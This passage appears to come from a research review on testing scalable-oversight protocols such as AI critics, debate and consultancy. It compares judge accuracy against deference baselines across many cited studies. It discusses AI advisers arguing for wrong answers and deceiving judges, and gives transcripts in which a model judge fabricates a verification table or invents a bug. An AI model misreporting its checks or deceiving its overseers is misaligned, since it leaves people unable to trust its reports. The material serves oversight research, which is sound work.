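In those three pairs, the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and the false rejection rate stayed roughly the same. With 20 wrong answers, as in the example above, a fall of 10 points would mean two fewer false acceptances. That gain is smaller than the rise in macro-F1 suggests. The effect also depended on how the judge performed alone. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rejected sound solutions too readily when it worked alone, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them. The other two pairs showed no gain, apparently because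 their critics were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

The results with human judges are weaker. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether people could judge work beyond their ability by reading a model's critiques and then critiques of those critiques. The 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations in mathematics and English. Without help, they got 44 per cent right in mathematics and 34 per cent in English. The table shows their accuracy as they received more material from one of two AI models, with average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 in brackets.

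| Subject and AI model | Two AI answers | Plus critiques of the answers | Plus critiques of the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53% (2.58) | 56% (3.16) | 55% (3.11) |
| Mathematics, larger model | 69% (3.38) | 70% (3.63) | 66% (3.47) |
| English, smaller model | 59% (3.75) | 67% (3.77) | 64% (3.80) |
| English, larger model | 67% (3.88) | 64% (3.86) | 72% (3.81) |

Wen and colleagues consider these results promising, and people were much more accurate than they were alone. But most of the improvement came from seeing two AI answers, before anyone read a critique. Adding critiques raised accuracy by about 3, 2 and 8 points in three comparisons and lowered it by 3 in the fourth. The percentages are consistent with a test of 64 questions, on which 3 points is only two questions, so the experiment is too small to distinguish a small benefit from chance. If an evaluation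 had compared people who had critiques with people who had no help, it would have attributed the benefit of seeing the answers to the critiques.

Recchia and colleagues isolated the effect of the extra help more cleanly. They gave 106 freelancers questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The answers were right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list was close to a critique, although it contained questions instead of claims about flaws. Everyone then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent. Ten other people who did the research with no AI help also averaged 73 per cent.

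The list may have failed because it was poor. Experts judged that only about 40 per cent of its points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A newer model might do better, but a laboratory would not have discovered the problem by counting how many points the model raised or how many of those points people looked up.

A benefit and a harm of similar size can also cancel out in an average. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this material. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right about 60 per cent of the time.

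When the assistant had judged a sentence correctly, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for people working alone. They did significantly worse than people working alone when the assistant had judged wrongly, so the two effects largely cancelled out. People who saw only the search results and quotations gained less when the assistant was right, reaching 79 per cent, but did not lose accuracy when it was wrong. This was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

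The advantage disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of raters had had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75 to 83 per cent, and the quotations no longer helped them. The version that included the assistant's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A laboratory that tested the protocol only once, on beginners, would have adopted an aid that its experienced staff did not need.

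### Confidence after a critique

Sending only doubtful cases for a second review works if judges are less confident when they are wrong. The programmers who checked assertions had an average confidence of about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so sending their least confident verdicts to a colleague would have caught few extra mistakes.

Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether a plain-English comment describing each assertion would help, and found that overall it did not. The most worrying comments were those that left out one of the assertion's conditions. They raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25, but accuracy was 54 per cent with them and 63 per cent with no comments. That difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the programmers were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Although these comments described the assertions rather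 than criticising them, an incomplete critique could mislead a judge in a similar way, by covering only some of the points the judge needs to check while seeming to cover them all.

Changes in confidence also did not match changes in accuracy in the examination experiment. After people read critiques, the largest rise in confidence, from 2.58 to 3.16, came with about two more correct answers. The largest gain in accuracy came with almost no change in confidence.

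Investigating an answer can also strengthen a mistaken belief. Recchia and colleagues found that their freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after investigating it, even when it was wrong and even when they stood to earn a bonus for each correct answer. In a separate study, 192 people discussed questions with an earlier model. Their confidence in the model's original answer rose even when that answer was wrong, though it rose more when the answer was right. The average changes would take someone from 50 per cent confidence to about 82 per cent when the model was right and about 69 per cent when it was wrong.

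The Brier score, which combines accuracy and confidence, can make judges look better than they are if they simply defer to a model that is usually right. In the same study, people who read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion were right on 73 per cent of questions, compared with 69 per cent for the others. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. Yet their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 against 0.329, apparently because they trusted the model less on the many questions it got right.

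A judge can catch more mistakes than another and still have a worse Brier score. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a model is right on 75 of 100 questions, and one judge always gives its answer a probability of 75 per cent. This judge never catches a mistake and has a Brier score of 0.375, using the version that adds the squared errors for both outcomes. Another judge gives the model's answer 55 per cent whenever it is right and 45 per cent whenever it is wrong. This judge reaches the correct verdict every time but has a worse score, 0.405, because its probabilities are so close to 50 per cent. The second judge is far more useful for oversight, and a laboratory could correct its hesitancy afterwards by making the probabilities more extreme.

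Confidence is useful when it separates easy cases from hard ones. Jain and colleagues ran their AI assistant 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. They accepted that verdict when confidence was above 62 per cent and otherwise used the majority vote of human raters. Accuracy on the full set was 87.7 per cent for the assistant alone, 89.3 per cent with this method, and 91.3 per cent when the raters could see the assistant's quotations.

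### Outcomes to record

1. Record false acceptances as a share of wrong answers and false rejections as a share of right ones. If the critic also gives a verdict, calculate both rates separately for the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong, because an overall rate can hide blind agreement.
2. Estimate the total cost of the errors for the mix of right and wrong answers expected in use. A single total can hide how much depends on a guess about what each error costs, so it helps to state the ratio at which the preferred judge would change.
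3. Report macro-F1 or the Matthews correlation for comparison with other experiments. Either can give similar scores to a lenient judge and a strict one.
4. Record confidence separately for right and wrong verdicts. The overall average can hide confident mistakes, and a good Brier score can hide deference to the model.
5. Count the real flaws found, the flaws invented and the time taken. These figures help to explain a result, but they can all improve while the verdicts get worse.

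## Choosing what to compare an AI debate against

Suppose people who read AI debates answer 65 per cent of a set of two-choice questions correctly. Whether that is a success or a failure depends on how they would have done without the debates. If the model behind the debates is right 75 per cent of the time when asked directly, a judge who accepts all its answers scores 75 per cent, so the debates lowered accuracy by 10 points. But suppose the comparison group instead hears a single AI adviser that researchers have told to argue for the right answer on half the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. A judge who always agrees with this adviser scores 50 per cent, and the same debates look like an improvement of 15 points.

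Many of the best-known experiments on debate compared it with an adviser that was right half the time. Fewer have tested whether debate is better than just asking the model.

### The possible comparisons

The simplest comparison is a judge who sees the question and the possible answers but gets no help. In assigned consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers chose, which is right half the time, and the judge can usually question the adviser. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Deference means asking the model and accepting its answer.

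The remaining option is to give the debate and the alternative equal time or computation. A debate with three rounds requires the model to write six arguments. A laboratory could instead ask the model the question about six times and take the most common answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which debate between models was no better than such a vote on reasoning problems. Human judges are limited mainly by time, so a fair comparison gives them as many minutes to search the web or read the source as they would spend on the debate.

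The table applies these comparisons to an invented case in which the model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly. The judge follows an adviser 90 per cent of the time when the adviser is right and 70 per cent when it is wrong. With debate, the judge gets 130 answers right, or 65 per cent.

| Comparison | Right answers out of 200 | Score | Apparent effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 110 | 55% | +10 points |
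| Assigned consultancy | 90 + 30 = 120 | 60% | +5 points |
| Open consultancy | 135 + 15 = 150 | 75% | −10 points |
| Deference to the model | 150 | 75% | −10 points |
| Most common of several answers from the model | 154 | 77% | −12 points |

The judge behaves identically in both kinds of consultancy and scores 15 points more in open consultancy only because the adviser is right more often. Even there, the judge's scepticism doesn't improve accuracy overall, because the judge catches 15 of the adviser's 50 mistakes but also rejects 15 of its 150 right answers.

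Researchers still have good reasons to use assigned consultancy. Recchia and colleagues point out that it produces wrong advice as often as right advice, so an experiment can measure the effect on both equally well. Kenton and colleagues use it to simulate a worst case, where a model was trained on feedback from people who could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Deferring to such a model would be unwise, even if it had been accurate on past questions.

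But assigned consultancy is a poor description of how people use models now, and open consultancy is closer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens everyday use to consultancy because a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. In everyday use, though, the model chooses that answer, and nobody has told it to give a wrong answer half the time.

### Experiments that hid the source from the judge

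Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They argued that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, and hoped that if both debaters argued as well as possible, each would do best by telling the truth. Experiments were needed to test whether real judges could follow such debates.

Most of the early experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a long story, while the judge had little or no access to it and relied on their arguments and quotations. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried this with human debaters and judges. Neither one nor two rounds of arguments significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

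Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after assigned consultancy with a human adviser. Debate lost this advantage when AI models took over both roles, with judges right 78 per cent of the time after debate and 80 per cent after consultancy. Dishonest human advisers had deceived the judges 40 per cent of the time, but the AI advisers argued poorly for wrong answers and the judges often saw through them. The score for assigned consultancy therefore depends on how well the adviser lies, so debate can look better simply because it is being compared with consultancy by more skilful liars.

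Results with AI debaters were much better a few months later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters science-fiction stories and a tool that checked whether their quotations were genuine. To keep the amount of reading equal, they limited each debater to 150 words a round and a lone adviser to 300.

| Judge | Alone | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
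|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also generated several versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers in consultancy made them less accurate. This result is encouraging for debate, where an opponent can expose a persuasive lie.

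Debate would have looked less impressive compared with deference. A model judge that could read the story answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so anyone who asked such a model for its answer and believed it would probably have done better than the judges who read debates. The experiment shows that debate can protect a judge from an adviser who may be lying about a text, but not that it is the best way to get answers from a model that usually tells the truth.

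Kenton and colleagues repeated the test with two more sets of questions about hidden texts and again found debate better than assigned consultancy. Debate was also better than the judge alone, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it could read the text itself. Hiding the text creates a gap that an honest debater can fill by quoting it. A gap in reasoning ability is harder to fill, because the judge may not understand the argument even when it has all the facts.

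### Experiments that hid nothing

The same study therefore included five sets of questions in mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, argued both sides. Debate was still better than assigned consultancy. Against the judge working alone, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
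|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the weakest judge could not learn much from the arguments, and that the strongest had nothing to learn from a copy of itself. The two judges in between are closest to the situation debate is meant for, and they gained little or nothing. Someone who read only the comparison with assigned consultancy would have expected a much larger gain.

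Assigned consultancy is also weak with human judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to assess factual claims. Both groups were more accurate after debates than after consultancy. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 per cent with consultancy and 10 per cent with debate.

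People who are unsure have little basis for resisting a single persuader. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which models persuaded people with low confidence of false claims as easily as true ones. The models were less successful with false claims when the person was already confident of the truth. Judges of difficult AI output will often be unsure, so they can expect little benefit on average from an adviser that is wrong half the time.

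### Advisers that choose their own answer

Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with open consultancy, using sessions they had already run. They asked the model each question directly and kept only the consultancy sessions in which it had been assigned the answer it chose. For debate, they tracked the debater defending that choice.

The model chose correctly on 88 per cent of questions about hidden texts, 84 per cent of those with nothing hidden and 71 per cent of those with images. A judge who always deferred to the model would get the same scores. In open consultancy, judges mostly agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they were much better at noticing when its choice was wrong, but somewhat more likely to reject it when it was right.

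Overall, open consultancy was more accurate than debate on questions about hidden texts. On the other questions, the two were about equal with the strongest judge, and debate was worse with weaker judges. Debate's advantage over consultancy had come from cases where the consultant was assigned a wrong answer. When an adviser is usually right, judges have fewer errors to catch and more chances to reject a right answer by mistake.

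Judges also caught wrong answers less often in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a model chooses wrongly on the harder questions, whereas researchers assign wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. A laboratory that measures how often judges catch assigned errors may therefore overestimate how often they will catch real ones.

Even open consultancy can be too easy to beat if the adviser isn't trained to convince the judge. Fabien Roger, the AI safety researcher who introduced the term, had a trained adviser in mind, but Kenton and colleagues used an untrained one, as did Recchia and colleagues in their experiments with people.

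### Two experiments in which people could have deferred

In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people who always deferred to the AI would have scored exactly 75 per cent. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions alone, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them read arguments for both answers before the discussion, a setup that resembles a one-round debate.

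Participants were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent of the time after the discussion. They were much more accurate than when judging alone, but significantly less accurate than deference, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants who had read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not clearly worse than deference. The others were clearly worse, at 69 per cent.

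Judges can correct some of a model's errors and still be less accurate than the model. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants answered 72 of those correctly. But their overall score of 71 per cent means they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but too little to produce a significant difference overall.

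Not all of the participants' successes showed good judgment. In 20 of the 72 conversations, GPT-3.5 simply gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work when a model is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

The freelancers in the second experiment, who checked GPT-4's answers online, each spent about 16 hours researching 48 questions. With or without GPT-4's list of points to research, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer without checking it. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did significantly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers offered $15 for each right answer.

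The ten people who searched the web without AI help provide a comparison with equal time. Their average was about the same, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 88 and 90 per cent, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50 and 58 per cent. Seeing the model's answer may have pulled everyone towards the model's accuracy, helping the worst researchers and holding back the best. The ten-person group is too small to establish this, and its members were not randomly assigned.

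Recchia and colleagues suggest, based on the freelancers' growing confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, that an evaluator who knows or can guess the model's answer may favour it before the protocol begins. Debate experiments usually hide the model's own answer from judges, so they leave out a bias that may be common in practice. A laboratory could test for this bias by telling some judges the model's answer before they read the debate.

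GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far weaker than current models, and the protocols were simple. Newer models might write more useful arguments and better research questions, but they also make it harder for a judge to do better than simply accepting the model's answer. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a judge who catches every mistake can raise accuracy by only 5 percentage points, and wrongly rejecting 6 per cent of the model's right answers would more than cancel that gain. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a protocol gave human judges an advantage over open consultancy with a leading model.

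### Sandwiching

An earlier study had reached a more optimistic conclusion. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. It uses a model that is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people work with the model to try to reach the experts' standard, and their answers are checked against the experts'. This imitates a future in which nobody is expert enough to check a model, except that experts are available to mark the results. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using questions with known answers instead of live experts.

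In a study by Bowman and colleagues, participants who discussed exam and reading questions with a model did better than either people or the model alone. This is a strict test because participants had to do better than they would have by working unaided or by simply accepting the model's answers. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a pattern that does not fit this explanation. On the examination questions, participants whose final answer was right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the reading questions, the number of messages made no difference.

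They propose that many participants followed a simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 55. A model gets 60 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and doesn't know. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the other 60, they get 40 + 36, or 76. That is much better than either scores alone, even though the person has evaluated none of the model's arguments. Once the model also answers those 40 questions correctly, the strategy is no better than accepting all of the model's answers.

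The reanalysis is suggestive but not conclusive, because people probably talk longer about harder questions and would get more of those wrong however skilfully they questioned the model. The reanalysis also doesn't explain the gain on the reading questions. But the strategy is easy to include as a comparison. A laboratory can record each judge's initial answer and confidence, then calculate what the judge would have scored by keeping the confident answers and using the model's answers for the rest.

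A much larger body of research suggests that Bowman's result is unusual. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. They tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and do better when creating content. The combination usually did better than both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

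Oversight protocols are mainly for decisions where the AI is better than the human, and human-AI combinations did worst on decisions of that kind. This is a reason to include deference to the AI as a comparison in a trial. It does not predict how debate will perform, because few of the many kinds of AI assistance tested resemble debate, and the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

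### A large experiment with people and model judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent evidence for debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights, and the false one was that it had only been funding exploratory research.

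Each participant chose a statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy defending an assigned statement. Then the participant chose again.

| | Debate (92 people) | Assigned consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
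| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

The gain with debate was statistically significant. With consultancy, people became slightly less accurate and much more confident, which is roughly what one would expect if they mostly trusted an adviser that was right half the time.

However, the debate group started 10 points behind the consultancy group. One reason is that 60 per cent of the consultancy group held a correct general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic airliners have existed, compared with 51 per cent of the debate group. After the sessions, the debate group was 9 points ahead, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval from −6 to 24. The difference in how much each group changed is more favourable to debate, at 19 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36 before any correction for the number of tests.

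The debate group started below 50 per cent, so its members could have been expected to improve somewhat just by guessing again. But 54 people started wrong and 38 started right, so if the 23 changes of mind had been random, about 14 would have been to the right answer and 9 to the wrong one. The actual split was 19 to 4. The debates probably moved people towards the truth, but not very far, since coin tosses would equal or beat the final score of 53 right out of 92 about 9 per cent of the time.

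Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. They asked another 89 people about one point, showed them a debate on it, and tested them on a different point within the same subject. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question and 58.4 per cent on the second. After correction for multiple tests, the comparison with chance had a p-value of 1.0, so the experiment provides no statistical support for a carry-over. They base their claim on how close 58.4 per cent is to the main debate group's 57.6 per cent, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to 13 points, wide enough to include a complete loss of the benefit.

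The highest scores came from voting. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority answer, which was right in 62.5 per cent of 72 groups. Giving more weight to the more confident members raised this to 65.3 per cent, a difference of only two groups, compared with 45.8 per cent before the debates. The researchers formed the groups afterwards, from people who had taken part in several experiments, and held no votes among people from the consultancy sessions. In an overlapping set of individual judges, 61 per cent were right after the debate, so voting may have added little. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

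Results for model judges were mixed. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Three other large models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 was also less accurate after consultancy, so it did no worse with debate than with consultancy, but worse with either than with no help.

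To imitate people's preconceptions, the researchers also told model judges to hold a true or false belief about the subject. Debate then significantly helped the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges. They had instructions both to keep their assigned belief and to revise it for good reasons, so the result may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

The experiment has no deference score because the researchers did not measure how often Claude Opus 4.5 itself knew the right answer, but the model judges' accuracy is a good indication. Without debate, the five large judges chose the right statement between 85 and 93 per cent of the time. A participant who had simply asked one of them would almost certainly have done far better than the 57.6 per cent that people achieved by reading debates, or the 65.3 per cent from weighted voting. Debate may still be useful for people who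 have reason to distrust the model, but it is a slow and unreliable way to answer a simple factual question, such as whether supersonic airliners existed.

### When two advisers disagree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests an alternative to debate in which the two advisers try to agree. Each reads the other's argument, identifies the specific point they disagree on, and may change its answer. If they agree, the judge sees their shared answer. In the paper's debates, each adviser has to keep defending its first answer.

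The researchers used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions that one of two models had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. Weaker models served as judges. The average scores let readers compare debate with nearly every alternative at once.

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Coin toss between the two advisers' answers | 50.0% |
| Two advisers who argue separately | 57.0% |
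| Advisers who try to agree | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger adviser's answer | 64.6% |

The advisers had already narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them right, so choosing between them at random would have matched debate's 30-point improvement over the judge alone. Two advisers who each wrote five rounds of arguments without seeing the other's helped the judge more than two who debated for five rounds.

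The new method is 13 points better than debate but slightly worse than accepting the stronger adviser's answer every time. The judge also contributed very little. The advisers agreed in 607 cases, and the judge adopted their answer in 605, including the cases where both were wrong. The paper assumes the advisers are generally honest. A judge who accepts nearly every agreed answer would offer little protection against a dishonest adviser.

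Deferring to the stronger adviser is a little harder than the table suggests, because someone has to know which adviser is stronger. A laboratory can usually estimate this from earlier questions with known answers, but the estimate may be wrong when the subject changes. A comparison based on past accuracy should allow for that.

### Picking a comparison

A laboratory should compare debate with what it would do without it. If engineers already read a model's explanation before they accept its code, the relevant comparison is open consultancy with the same time per program. If the laboratory would otherwise use the model's output unread, the comparison is deference. Assigned consultancy is a useful additional test of how judges cope with an adviser that may be trying to mislead them.

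Deference is an easy comparison to include. Researchers only need to ask the model for its own answer before assigning the debaters their sides. They can then calculate the deference score without recruiting anyone, and report the judges' accuracy separately for questions the model got right and those it got wrong.

Those two figures show how the result would change with a more or less accurate model. Let *a* and *c* be the judge's accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong, and let *p* be the share of questions the model gets right. The judge's overall score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*, which is higher than the deference score *p* only if *p* is less than *c*/(*c* + 1 − *a*). In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, *a* was about 0.82 and *c* was 0.375, so people who judged that well would do better than deference only if the model was right less than about 68 per cent of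 the time. The calculation assumes that *a* and *c* stay the same, which is optimistic if a better model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

A protocol that scores below deference can still be the right choice. Deference catches no mistakes, so it is dangerous where a single false acceptance does great harm. It is also useless for training, because a judge who approves everything gives the model the same reward for right and wrong answers. For those purposes, the laboratory should compare debate with open consultancy on the errors that matter most, and decide how heavily to weigh each type of error before it sees the results.

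## Checking that the protocol is carried out

When a trial finds that a protocol made verdicts no more accurate, the idea behind it may be wrong, or the judges may not have done what the idea assumes. The laboratory should drop the protocol if the idea is wrong, but if the judges didn't follow it, the laboratory has learned only that its instructions did not work. Most of the British analysts who learned ACH did not follow its central rule, so their results are better evidence about teaching ACH than about the rule.

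To tell the two apart, a laboratory needs to record each step. For the file-opening program, it would log whether the critic named a specific path, whether the judge tried it, what happened, and whether the verdict followed from the result. If judges tried the path nearly every time and were still no more accurate, the idea failed, at least on those tasks. If they tried it only one time in ten, nobody has really tested the idea. The log should include the command the judge ran, because judges who skip a step may still report doing it.

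### Why comparing those who complied misleads

If a laboratory uses such a record to exclude the cases where judges skipped the step, a protocol that has no effect can appear to improve judgment. Suppose the laboratory randomly assigns 100 programs to judges who must test every objection the critic raises, and 100 to judges who work as usual, and that testing objections makes no difference. Each group has 60 easy programs, of which judges get 90 per cent right, and 40 hard ones, of which they get half right. Judges skip the test more often when a program is long and confusing, so they complete it on 50 easy programs and only 10 hard ones. They get about 83 per cent of those 60 programs right, compared with 74 per cent of all 100 in the other group, because a larger share of the 60 are easy.

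| | Programs | Right verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges working as usual | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Judges told to test objections, all programs | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| The same judges, where they did the test | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| The same judges, where they skipped it | 40 | 24 | 60% |

Comparing the last two rows suggests that testing objections raises accuracy by 23 points, and comparing the third row with the first suggests 9 points. The true effect is zero. Random assignment made the two groups of 100 alike, but sorting one of them by compliance creates subgroups that are no longer comparable to each other or to the other group.

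*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory surgical checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower for patients whose checklist was complete and 57 per cent higher for those whose checklist was left blank. Teams probably skip the checklist when a patient is in immediate danger, and Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the apparent harm from leaving it blank. It would also exaggerate the benefit of completing it. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* is a retrospective study and, despite its title, concludes only that adherence was associated with lower mortality.

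Researchers can measure the effect of a laboratory introducing the protocol by comparing all the judges assigned to it with all those who were not. They can then estimate the effect of following the protocol by dividing that difference by the share of cases in which judges complied. If accuracy is 4 points higher in the assigned group and its judges followed the protocol in 40 per cent of cases, the effect in those cases is about 10 points. This assumes that the instruction did not affect accuracy in the other 60 per cent and that nobody in the comparison group followed the protocol unprompted. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the margin of error by 2.5, and lower compliance increases it further, so the estimate is too imprecise to be useful when hardly anyone complied.

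### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues examined judges' verdicts in debate experiments and how the judges reached them. They compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. They also had a model, Claude Opus, read a sample of the judges' reasoning and record whether each judge had done any checking itself, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample.

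The table shows the gain in macro-F1 with its 95 per cent confidence interval, then how often the critic was wrong about the answers and how often the judge was wrong when it saw only the answer. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it did its own checking.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate | Critic wrong | Judge wrong alone | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
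|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 11% | 22% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 9% | 24% | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 22% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 20% | 17% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 24% | 25% | 67% | 53% |

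Debate helped in the first three pairings. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which is why the paper reports a range of 7 to 16. Debate made no detectable difference in the last two pairings, and the experiment was large enough to detect gains of about 3 to 5 points.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and neither held in the last two. In all five pairings, the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone is not enough for debate to help. The stronger models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems and judged 76 to 91 per cent of solutions correctly.

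Rebuttals had no measurable value in any of the three successful pairings. In the last pairing, they moved 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but the judge did no better overall. With rebuttals, a full debate between Opus models cost about $1.55 a puzzle, roughly twice as much as a single statement from the critic. Adding more one-sided argument was no substitute for the critic. When the researchers gave judges two independent advisers who each defended their own answer, one judge did about as well as with a single adviser and another did worse.

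### When the judge stops checking

The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after consultancy, 31 per cent after debate, and 16 per cent when it read only the critic's opening statement. Having a critic seems to have made the judge less likely to do its own checking.

Transcripts show the difference. One program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. It rejected a total as too small only if it was less than the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is nearly twice that number. Working alone, the Qwen3.5-35B judge went through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, filled in a table of ticks, and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked out the formula itself, tried three nodes with a total of three, saw the smallest possible total was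 five, and rejected the program.

In the other transcript, a critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when the input was 0, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge drew up a table stating that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge then approved the program with a confidence of 0.99. A laboratory that measured compliance by counting verification tables would have recorded this as a thorough check.

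Telling the judge to check does not guarantee better verdicts either. The original prompt required the judge to trace an example and to treat the stronger model's defence as biased. When the researchers removed these instructions and two others, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved by 8 points in consultancy and barely changed in debate. So about half of debate's original advantage over consultancy in that pairing came from instructions that hurt the judge in consultancy. The gpt-oss judge got worse without the instructions, by 5.5 points in debate, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format.

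A judge can also carry out the check badly. In one debate, both debaters rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge overruled them because of a bug it had invented. The line of code just above the supposed bug prevented that error. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the instruction to construct an independent counterexample encouraged the judge's mistake.

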